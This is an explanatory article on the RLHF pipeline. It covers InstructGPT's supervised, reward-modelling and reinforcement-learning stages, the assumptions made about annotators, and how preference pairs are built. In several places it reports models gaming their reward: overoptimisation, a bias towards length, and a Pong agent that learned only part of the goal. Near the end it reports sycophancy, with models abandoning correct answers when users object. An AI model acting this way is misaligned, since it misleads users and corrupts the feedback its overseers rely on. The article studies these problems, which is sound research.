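# Reward models trained on human preference pairs: what the pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning assumes about annotators

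## The three training stages and what they take annotators to be doing

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To train it, developers have people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. The reward model then scores answers in place of those people. A second language model writes the answers, and further training changes that model so that its scores rise. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The release of ChatGPT made it famous, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

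The people who supply the judgements are called annotators, or "labelers" in many papers. The answers they write and the choices they make are the pipeline's evidence of what a good answer looks like. The quality of that evidence depends on who the annotators are, what instructions they had, how carefully they read and whether they had an opinion at all.

The standard example is InstructGPT, a model from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text. That is a different goal from doing what a user asks, which GPT-3 often failed to do. The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and trained the model in three stages.

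| Stage | Training prompts | What annotators supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt | A model that imitates those answers |
| Reward modelling | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt | A model that scores answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing | The final model, InstructGPT |

### One prompt through the three stages

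One prompt written by the contractors defines serendipity as events turning out happily by chance, then asks for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 responded with three more vocabulary exercises, each a faulty definition of serendipity followed by the same request. This is a reasonable guess at how a worksheet might continue, but it is no use to the person who asked.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a contractor writes the answer, which for this prompt was "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." Any answer to a prompt, from a person or a model, is a completion, and a completion that serves as an example to imitate is a demonstration. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The resulting model usually answers the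 question. Contractors also wrote most of the prompts at this stage, 11,295 of the 12,725, partly because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

In the second stage, an annotator ranks several completions of each prompt from best to worst. The supervised model produces most of these completions. The paper prints no ranking for the serendipity prompt, so suppose the model wrote four completions: a correct sentence, a correct sentence preceded by a definition, a sentence that uses the word to mean bad luck, and another definition. One annotator might rank them in that order. Another might put the version with the definition first, finding it more helpful. Either ranking gives six preference pairs, each made of two completions of the prompt and a label marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. A ranking of nine completions gives 36 pairs. Because each ranking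 gives several pairs, the reward model learned from roughly ten times as many pairs as there were prompts.

The reward model is a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next token, has been replaced by one that outputs a number. Training pushes the chosen completion's score above the rejected one's. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two scores determines the odds of an annotator preferring one completion to the other. The trained model can then score completions no person has read. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion.

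No annotator takes part in the third stage. The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of a supervised model. It receives a prompt and writes a completion, which the reward model scores. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring completions more likely. InstructGPT's policies went through 256,000 such rounds, all on prompts that customers had sent to earlier versions of the model. A contractor wrote the serendipity prompt, so it can only stand in for a customer's prompt here.

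The finished model's answer to the prompt is still available. InstructGPT restated the definition, then described a woman named Lori who moved to a city, started looking for work and by serendipity found a marketing job with a company she loves. The answer took 55 words, compared with the contractor's 14. One example cannot show why the answer was longer, but half of the demonstrations for contractors' prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, so imitation is an unlikely source of the extra length. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF.

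One term in the third stage holds the policy back. At every token, training subtracts a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the logarithm of how much likelier the policy now makes that token than the supervised model did. Averaged over many completions, this quantity is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting point. For a prompt x and a completion y, the policy's total reward is

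R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the completion, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT's β was 0.02. A completion that has become a thousand times likelier than it was at the start therefore loses about 0.14 points, which is the score gap that corresponds to annotators splitting 53 to 47. The penalty is gentle, though over a long completion the ratios multiply up.

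Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the term. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps completions close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the scores deserve trust only near what people have judged. Researchers use "overoptimisation" for training beyond the point where higher scores mean better completions.

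The procedure worked by the annotators' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same vendors. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that when the same workforce trains and evaluates a model, a good result shows that the model fits those people's judgements, but not whether the judgements capture what the developers care about.

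### Why annotators compare

Instead of comparing pairs, annotators could have written every answer or given each completion a mark out of ten. The case against relying on written answers goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which presented a way to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. Its best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could steer the robot's joints through the movement, but anyone can say which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. 900 such comparisons were enough to train the robot, and the researchers made them in under an hour.

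Text is different because people can write answers for the model to imitate, and in the first stage they do. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it trains the model to copy poor demonstrations as well as good ones. The model can at least learn from a comparison that one completion is worse than another.

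Marks out of ten have a different problem, which is that people use them inconsistently. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found much the same with text. In early trials people struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. This is thin evidence for a practice that a whole field adopted, because both reports are short remarks without published measurements of consistency, and Ziegler's is a footnote. Christiano and colleagues did run an experiment, but it tested how well a reward model learns when a program supplies either error-free scores or error-free comparisons. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, while on Atari video games neither was consistently better. Ouyang and colleagues doubted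 that comparisons are the most efficient form of feedback, and suggested that annotators might edit completions or write criticisms of them.

A reward model is trained on the comparisons because it would be too expensive to have people keep judging outputs themselves. InstructGPT's third stage required scores for 256,000 completions in every training run, and the team made many runs. Christiano and colleagues managed with human feedback on less than 1% of what their systems did.

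### From video clips to customers' prompts

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language. Annotators picked the best of four continuations by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and 5,000 such choices were enough to make its prose reliably positive or descriptive. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 labels the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some annotators treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In response, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their annotators and started from a model already fine-tuned on written summaries. After a correction for length, annotators preferred the team's larger model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own about 65% of the time. InstructGPT kept this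 procedure but extended the task from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type.

### What the stages take for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the use of human comparisons: that each annotator has a preference about the completions, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. The full pipeline, from the first demonstration to the last round of reinforcement learning, rests on a few more.

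1. Demonstrators show the behaviour that the developers want. Supervised fine-tuning copies whatever the contractor wrote, including the mistakes.
2. Annotators do the task in good faith. They read the completions and apply the instructions, where a tired or hurried person might rely on a shortcut such as looking for copied sentences.
3. Annotators have a preference, and the task captures it. Somebody with no view about two completions can still click on one, and the resulting label looks like any other.
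4. Their mistakes are random. Independent slips average out as labels accumulate, but a mistake that most annotators make in the same direction does not. Christiano and colleagues wrote the assumption into their formula, as a 10% chance that a person answers by tossing a coin.
5. Annotators can be treated as one person. A reward model gives each completion one score, whoever is asking. For reasons of cost only one contractor labelled most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so for most pairs the data cannot show whether a second would have agreed.
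6. Their labels carry over to completions that reinforcement learning will later produce. People judge what the model writes today, and the reward model has to score what it will write after thousands of updates.

The last assumption had already failed in a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, a system learning the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the policy was trained towards that part. Ouyang and colleagues could in principle repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's completions each time, but most of their comparisons were of completions from supervised models.

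How well the six conditions hold depends on the comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those where one completion is clearly better, probably meet them well enough. They expect more problems when annotators judge political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

Ouyang and colleagues were candid about the fifth assumption. They write that their method aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. They also describe how people other than the 40 contractors shaped the result. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for which the contractors ranked outputs. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the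 group towards people connected to the company.

The researchers also changed the instructions, telling contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They said the evaluation criteria were what they really cared about. By their own account, then, the labelling instructions made the preferences that trained the reward model somewhat different from the ones they wanted. They did this deliberately, because deciding when a model should refuse a user raised design questions that they left for later.

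### Where the pipeline stands in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF attracted much of the interest in post-training, which covers whatever developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training". Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or testing the model's code. *PaperGym* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach for training models to reason. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

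When a program can check an answer, such as a sum, no annotator has to rank the results, so most of the six assumptions are no longer needed. But no such program exists for much of what people ask of a chatbot. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and coding, verifying an answer does not settle what to reward, since developers may also care about style, consistency or length.

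Direct preference optimisation, a widely used relative of RLHF, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It has one fewer stage than the RLHF pipeline but makes nearly all the same assumptions about annotators.

Written rubrics change the annotators' role more. A rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, often specific to the prompt. An AI judge, a language model that replaces the human annotator, checks the answer against each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, makes it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Preference labels can still have a smaller role. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) have a teacher model produce rubrics and verdicts without seeing the labels,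 and use the labels only to decide which of its outputs to keep for training. The labels also serve to test reward models by measuring preference accuracy, the share of pairs on which a reward model agrees with the label. Liu and Wang found that higher preference accuracy did not necessarily lead to a better policy.

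## Demonstrations and the supervised model

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the people who write demonstrations have to understand from the prompt alone what the user wanted and write an answer worth copying.

How hard it is to infer what a user wants depends on where the prompt came from. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT wrote most of the demonstration prompts themselves, and someone who invents a task and supplies its answers knows what the task is for. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for arbitrary tasks, for tasks based on what customers had said they wanted to do, and for instructions with worked examples, such as a request to judge the mood of a tweet followed by several labelled tweets. The researchers built several training examples from each set of worked examples by varying which ones appeared in the prompt, so the 11,295 contractor-written prompts contain fewer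 than 11,295 separate tasks.

The other 1,430 prompts came from customers. The contractors were told to infer what the user intended, to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and to allow for wishes that users seldom state, such as wanting the answer to be true. One sample prompt, which the researchers invented to resemble real ones, reads in full "start with where". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors were not the users and could misunderstand what a user meant. Agreement between contractors would not rule out such a misunderstanding, since they all saw the same few words and none of the context.

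Customers supplied only 11% of the prompts for demonstrations but 80% of those for rankings. Annotators therefore did most of their guessing about users' intentions in the ranking stage.

Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chat model wrote both the prompt and its answer. *Llama 2* (2023) gives two examples. In one, the annotator asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each, and then wrote ten rhyming lines. In the other, the annotator asked for a brutal roasting with swearing, and then wrote a polite refusal. The second annotator knew what the prompt was asking for, having written it, but demonstrated Meta's policy instead. A good demonstration is therefore an answer the developer wants the model to copy, which may not be what the user asked for.

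Writing demonstrations takes skill, and developers have tested for it only roughly. Candidates for the InstructGPT job answered a small set of sensitive prompts. Researchers scored each answer out of seven, and candidates needed an average of about six to pass. *Llama 2* reports that even proficient annotators varied widely in their writing, and that by imitation the model could learn to write only as well as the best of them.

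### How an answer becomes a training signal

For a prompt x and a demonstration made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. A token that the model already expected with 90% probability adds 0.1 to the loss, while one that it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. The sum usually covers only the answer. The model reads the prompt, but Meta's team set the loss on its tokens to zero, so that Llama 2 learned to answer users and not to imitate them.

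Because the loss is a sum over tokens, long demonstrations influence the model more than short ones. Some training code instead averages the loss so that each example has equal weight, but *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that weighting each token equally generally worked better. Under equal token weighting, an annotator who writes 400 words has about ten times the influence of one who writes 40. In the Amazon recipe described in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), mathematics and multi-step coding tasks supply 19% of the examples but 49% of the tokens that the model learns to produce.

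### What the later stages inherit

The supervised model writes most of the completions that annotators compare, so they have no chance to prefer a kind of response it never produces. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain to leave its altered state. Under the guidelines for the final evaluations, annotators were to favour answers that reject a false premise, so they would presumably have preferred an answer saying that eating socks isn't important. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn the right response.

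The supervised model is also the anchor of the KL penalty, a light one in InstructGPT's case. A more serious obstacle is that the policy has to produce a good answer before the reward model can reward it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection AI, puts a number on this. If a share p of the model's completions show some behaviour, then under the report's reinforcement learning algorithm the log-odds of that behaviour grow at a rate of roughly

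2c · g · p(1 − p)

where c is a constant of the training set-up and g measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives. A behaviour found in half of all completions grows about 250 times faster than an equally well-rewarded one found in a thousandth of them, and a behaviour that never occurs does not grow at all. A related formula for the reward itself, which the team fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Bad habits obey the same arithmetic, so the team used its forecasts to find ones that reinforcement learning would amplify, such as needless formatting, and changed the filters or the reward.

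A third inheritance is less certain. Developers often build the reward model from the supervised model. *Llama 2* explains that the two models then have the same information, whereas a reward model with less information than the chat model might reward invented facts. Ouyang and colleagues also describe their method this way, but, mostly for historical reasons, their final reward model started from a different 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on public question-answering and language datasets. They got similar results when they started from the supervised model or from plain GPT-3, so the starting point seems to have mattered little, at least for InstructGPT.

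The demonstrations also set the zero point of InstructGPT's reward scale. Before reinforcement learning, the team shifted all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore meant that the reward model rated a completion above the average demonstration.

### Sixteen passes through the data

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. With more passes, the models' answers kept getting better scores from the reward model and better ratings from humans, even though the validation loss rose after the first pass. This loss rises when a model gives less probability to demonstrations held back from training, and a rise is the standard sign that the model is memorising its training examples.

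The measures can diverge because validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one particular wording. A prompt may have hundreds of good answers, and the held-out demonstration is one. A model that assigns too much probability to its own phrasing scores badly, since cutting the probability of a single token in the demonstration from 10% to 1% adds 2.3 to that token's loss. A person reading the model's answer does not see these probabilities.

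The team chose its final supervised models by reward-model score because it had found that this score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. This method is circular, since the contractors whose rankings trained the reward model belonged to the same small group that wrote the demonstrations. If those contractors were too easily impressed by confident answers, the reward model would learn to score such answers highly and so favour a supervised model that produced them. The contractors would then confirm the choice in their own ratings.

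The team also used the reward model's scores to choose the versions of two rival models, each of which the team had trained on about a million examples from public datasets. The scores also decided a contest between two of the researchers to write the best introductory text for getting GPT-3 to follow instructions. Every contender therefore entered the final comparison in its highest-scoring version. This was fair to the contenders, but it gave the contractors' preferences even more influence.

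This circularity did not extend directly to reinforcement learning, which started from a separate supervised model. The team trained that model for only two passes over the demonstrations, mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, and chose the learning rate by validation loss.

Training for sixteen passes now seems to be a practice for small datasets. The Llama 2 and Tulu 3 teams both used two passes, and the Tulu 3 team found no benefit from more. Chang and colleagues, with about 700 times as many examples as InstructGPT, ran three passes, and the training loss fell each time the data repeated. Scores on separate tests of mathematics, science and instruction following had levelled off during the first pass, so they used a version of the model from partway through the second. Tests with checkable answers avoid the circularity, but only for the skills they cover.

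### When a model writes the demonstrations

Early evidence favoured training on a modest number of answers written by people for that purpose. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's supervised model to each of two models trained on public datasets about 70% of the time, although it was trained on only around 13,000 examples. Meta's team got better results when it replaced millions of public examples with examples from its own vendors, and it stopped collecting them at 27,540.

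The team moved annotators from writing answers to comparing them, partly because of an informal check. It compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the supervised model and was surprised to find that the model's were often competitive.

Models generated most of the supervised data for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that reverses the order of InstructGPT's first two stages. Meta first trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons of completions, starting from the pretrained model. The best available chat model then generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one as the demonstration. The process ran for six rounds, with newer models generating the answers in later rounds. Because the reward model selected the demonstrations, any fault in the annotators' comparisons could affect them too.

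Much of the work went into cleaning the data. Early batches were full of emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and the team used rules to reduce them. The reward model and a Llama model that graded answers often gave high ratings to different examples, so the team kept any example that either rated highly. A strict filter for code made the model worse, mainly because it removed answers to the hardest problems, so the team had to revise those answers until they passed.

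In the same work, smaller Llama models improved markedly when trained on code written by a larger one, but the largest, with 405 billion parameters, gained nothing from training on its own output and sometimes got worse. A model that is already the strongest available needs some outside check on its answers, and Meta solved the problem by running the code and its tests and training only on dialogues that passed.

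Developers of open models have usually been able to use answers from a stronger model. The *Tulu 3* team kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write most of the rest. One set of model-written examples taught the model to obey precise constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Training without the team's model-written sets cut the score on a test of such constraints from 72.8 to 53.6, although the team had based the constraint examples on the constraint types in that test. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Chang and colleagues commissioned no human writing. They took their 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, many of which contain answers by DeepSeek-R1 and other open models.

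A separate supervised fine-tuning stage is sometimes unnecessary. *It's All Training* (2026) reports on small language models pretrained on synthetic text that already contains instructions and answers in the right format. These models followed instructions without supervised fine-tuning, whereas models of the same size trained on web text needed it to produce a valid multiple-choice answer.

People still write demonstrations. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), built for a family of Polish models, employed more than 50 graduates and gave new annotators four weeks of training.

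### What a stronger model does not know

Using a stronger model to write the demonstrations mostly helps with the second requirement, that the answers be worth copying. It helps less with the first, identifying the user's intention, because the model has to infer it from the same prompt a contractor would get.

A model used to write demonstrations also passes on habits from its own training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes sampling about 930,000 examples from a finished model and training a new model on them in place of the original supervised data. The new model did about as well as the original on the benchmarks, except for one test of instruction following. So a developer who trains on another model's answers probably also adopts some of its makers' decisions about when to refuse, how much to hedge and how long an answer should be. Those decisions began with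 other annotators, who followed instructions the developer may never see.

Some answers are wrong because another model gave them, such as answers about who built the assistant. The *Tulu 3* team deleted answers that mentioned models or their developers. Reflection AI taught Beam its identity with both handwritten and generated examples.

"I don't know" is harder to demonstrate, because whether it is the right answer to a factual question depends on whether the model being trained can answer correctly, and that model may fail on questions its teacher can answer. Beam rarely answered "I don't know" at first, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward. Reflection AI took an earlier version of Beam and sampled many answers to each question. If every answer was either wrong or "I don't know", and most were "I don't know", it used an "I don't know" answer as the demonstration.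 If every answer was either correct or "I don't know", and most were correct, it used a correct one. Two-thirds of the resulting examples were "I don't know" answers. Neither a contractor nor a stronger model could have written these examples from the prompt alone.

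## Where the chosen and rejected completions come from

An annotator can choose only between the completions shown, and the developer decides who or what writes them. Both may be samples from the supervised model, or one may come from a person, a different model or a later version of the model in training. This decision affects how hard the comparison is. It also affects what the reward model can learn, because the label records which completion the annotator preferred but not why.

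### One dataset, several sources

Stiennon and colleagues used most of these sources in their summarisation project and published the number of comparisons for each combination. They trained their final reward models on about 64,700 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which break down as follows.

| Kind of pair | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The poster's own summary and a model's | 28,242 | 44% |
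| Two summaries from the same model | 26,831 | 41% |
| Summaries from two different models | 9,636 | 15% |

The team had no systematic plan for this mixture and sampled from whichever models seemed best at the time.

Two samples from the same model share a style, so a preference between them usually depends on content. Such pairs also resemble the comparisons that matter in reinforcement learning, where the policy has to learn which of its own possible answers is better. But the two samples may barely differ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports synthetic experiments in which randomly drawn pairs behaved much like pairs picked for their similarity. It proposes having annotators compare answers to different prompts, which helped the reward model most when the answers to a single prompt lacked variety.

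The poster's own summary is a human reference, an existing answer written by a person. References give the reward model examples of writing that no model produced, and they cost nothing where people have already written them. They also helped the team monitor its annotators. Most batches included some pairs of a reference and a supervised model's summary, so a change in how often annotators preferred the reference would have suggested that their standards were drifting. The disadvantage of references is that people and models write differently in ways unrelated to quality.

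Pairs from two different models, or from two checkpoints (versions of one model saved at different points in training), are an intermediate case. All the models in this project had learned to summarise from the same Reddit data, so their styles were probably close. But if training works, annotators usually prefer the later checkpoint's output, and many of the labels only confirm what the developer already expected.

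About 18% of the comparisons included a best-of-n summary. To make one, the team sampled n summaries from a supervised model, scored them all with an earlier reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. Annotators therefore saw the summaries that the reward model rated most highly, including any that it overrated, and their labels could correct it. The method needs no further training of the policy, but it uses n samples to get one completion and does not move far from the supervised model. Its KL divergence from that model is

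log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.2 for 64 samples and only 5.2 for 512. The team's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18. Best-of-n summaries can therefore show annotators what mild optimisation produces, but not what a long run of reinforcement learning will.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

How often annotators agreed with the researchers depended heavily on the pair. Agreement was about 65% when the least proficient annotators compared two samples from one reinforcement-learning policy, and about 85% when the most proficient compared a supervised model's summary with a reference. This difference reflects both the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the annotator. The researchers' agreement with one another is a better measure of difficulty alone, and it ranged from about 65% to about 80% on the same two kinds of pair. The choice of pair therefore seems to change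 agreement by about 15 percentage points.

Easy pairs alone are not the best training data, because they soon stop being informative. Under the usual training method, a pair that the reward model already predicts with 99% confidence changes the model's parameters about a fiftieth as strongly as one it predicts with 50% confidence. The model can learn more from hard pairs, even though their labels are noisier. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels that annotators had given with low confidence, the reward model became less accurate, although each of those labels was less useful than a confident one.

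Easy pairs can also teach a reward model the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants a reward model for questions about medicines. A nurse writes one answer to each question and a language model writes the other. Annotators rightly prefer the nurse's answer every time because the nurse is more careful, giving the correct dose in 95% of answers compared with the language model's 65%. The language model also happens to use bullet points in 90% of its answers, and the nurse in 10%.

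Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a single feature reveals in such a dataset. If one writer supplies every chosen completion and another every rejected one, and the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen and p_r of the rejected, then someone who looks only at that feature can pick the chosen completion with accuracy

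½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

This is 65% for the correct dose and 90% for bullet points, so a reward model trained to predict the labels improves its predictions more by using bullet points than by learning doses. No check on the annotators would reveal the problem, since they agree perfectly and every label is right. The problem appears in reinforcement learning, when the language model writes all the completions and the reward model may favour a wrong dose in plain paragraphs over a correct one in a list.

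Collecting more pairs of this kind doesn't help, because the difference in habits belongs to the two writers and does not average out. If the nurse always wins, the score that best fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry model is

r(y) = log [p_nurse(y) / p_model(y)]

where each p is the probability that the writer in question would produce the completion y. This score measures how much more likely the nurse is to have written the text. Correct doses raise it only to the extent that they distinguish the nurse from the model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove an equivalent result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

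If both answers in each pair came from the language model, bullet points would be as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, unless annotators cared about them or about something that tended to accompany them.

Real pairs of models differ in similar ways. Curci and colleagues had larger and smaller models from the same family answer the same prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. With Google's Gemma 2 models, the chosen answer was longer in 87% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models. Answers from a pair of OLMo 2 models were almost the same length, but their formatting still distinguished them. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold type and hash signs ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for another pair of models, which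 they picked to show how extreme the problem can become.

The references in the summarisation data were a much weaker clue. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference was between 24 and 48 tokens long, which limited differences in length. In the final evaluation, annotators preferred the references to a large supervised model's summaries only 57% of the time, and they usually preferred the reinforcement-learning policies' summaries to the references. A reward model that had only learned to recognise human writing would have predicted those labels badly.

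### Cutting pairs from a pool

Another way to stop the source from predicting the label is to use many sources. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the widely used *UltraFeedback* dataset this way. They had four models answer each of 63,967 prompts, drawing the models at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, Google's Bard and several sizes of Llama 2. To vary the answers further, they added a randomly chosen instruction to each prompt, such as to be honest or helpful. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

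The team included strong and weak models from the same family so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. This weakens the link between style and quality but can't remove it. GPT models scored highest on all four aspects, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, so any trait that strong models share still predicts the label.

Cui and colleagues turned scores into pairs by averaging each answer's scores on the four aspects and marking the answer with the higher average as chosen. The four answers to each prompt make six pairs, so the dataset could have had at most 383,802 pairs. It has 340,025, and ties probably account for most of the difference. Averaging creates ties between quite different answers. For example, scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have the same average as four 4s, although a user might care a great deal about which aspect got the 1.

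Many researchers use a smaller version with one pair per prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the chosen answer as the one with the highest overall score and the rejected answer as a random pick from the other three. This rule widens the typical gap between the two answers. It also means the second-best answer can only appear as rejected, even when it is very good.

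Developers can form new preference pairs from a pool of scored completions without collecting new judgements. They can require a wider gap between the chosen and rejected scores, leave out weak models or change the weight of each aspect. But the pairs depend on scores given to answers one at a time or in small groups, and people find it hard to score consistently, which is one reason an AI judge usually scores the pool.

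### Edited and worsened answers

An annotator can also improve a completion by hand, so that the edited version ranks above the original. The two texts then differ only in what the annotator thought worth changing, which makes the reason for the preference unusually clear. However, editing takes longer than choosing between two completions, and it requires the annotator to be able to produce the better answer, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

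Stiennon and colleagues used edits only to test their reward models. They asked annotators to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher 83% of the time and the smaller one 79%. Training on ordinary comparisons had therefore enabled the models to detect quite small improvements. They did worse on edits that shortened a summary. The larger model scored these higher only 63% of the time, whereas people preferred them 76% of the time. Edits of this kind would make useful training pairs because they separate quality from length.

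Developers can also create a rejected completion by making an answer worse on purpose. In another test, the team swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, so that actions were attributed to the wrong person. The two reward models preferred the original 93% and 97% of the time. A program can produce many such pairs, and nobody has to label them because the altered version is worse by design. But if a policy never confuses who did what, training the reward model to spot that mistake does not improve the policy. A reward model that is already right 97% of the time also has little left to learn from more examples of the same kind.

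### Pairs from two weak models

A cheaper way to get rejected completions is to use a weaker model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) paired answers to the same prompts from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, without a person or AI judge comparing the two. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's judgements 80.5% of the time.

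They used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter supervised version of Tulu 3 on these pairs. This model was about as capable as the one that wrote the chosen answers. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which included answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, raised its score to 63.0.

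The proposed explanation is that training on pairs teaches a model the direction of the difference between two answers, and the model can continue in that direction beyond both of them. A small experiment shows this. A Llama model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer wrote slightly fewer after being trained to imitate answers with three. When trained instead to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. The risk is that this kind of training can push a model far past what annotators wanted.

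The *Olmo 3* team adopted the method for its reasoning model. *Olmo 3* reports that further supervised training on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but that the same texts became useful once the team paired them with worse ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, about half of the 260,000 pairs matched a completion from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs, whose completions came from a pool of 23 models.

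This replaces the assumption that annotators judge well with the assumption that all the larger model's habits are worth copying. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that models can pick up the bad habit of abandoning correct answers when a user objects. They asked models factual questions and objected to their correct answers. Olmo 3 gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Yet only 4% of the preference data was multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found no example in it of a model giving in to a mistaken objection.

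The cause seems to be the difference between the two Qwen models, since the larger gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on their pairs alone brought the rate to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The pairs GPT-4.1 judged produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did. Attempts to find and remove the responsible examples had little effect. This suggests that the signal is spread thinly over many pairs, so an annotator reading them one by one would probably find nothing wrong.

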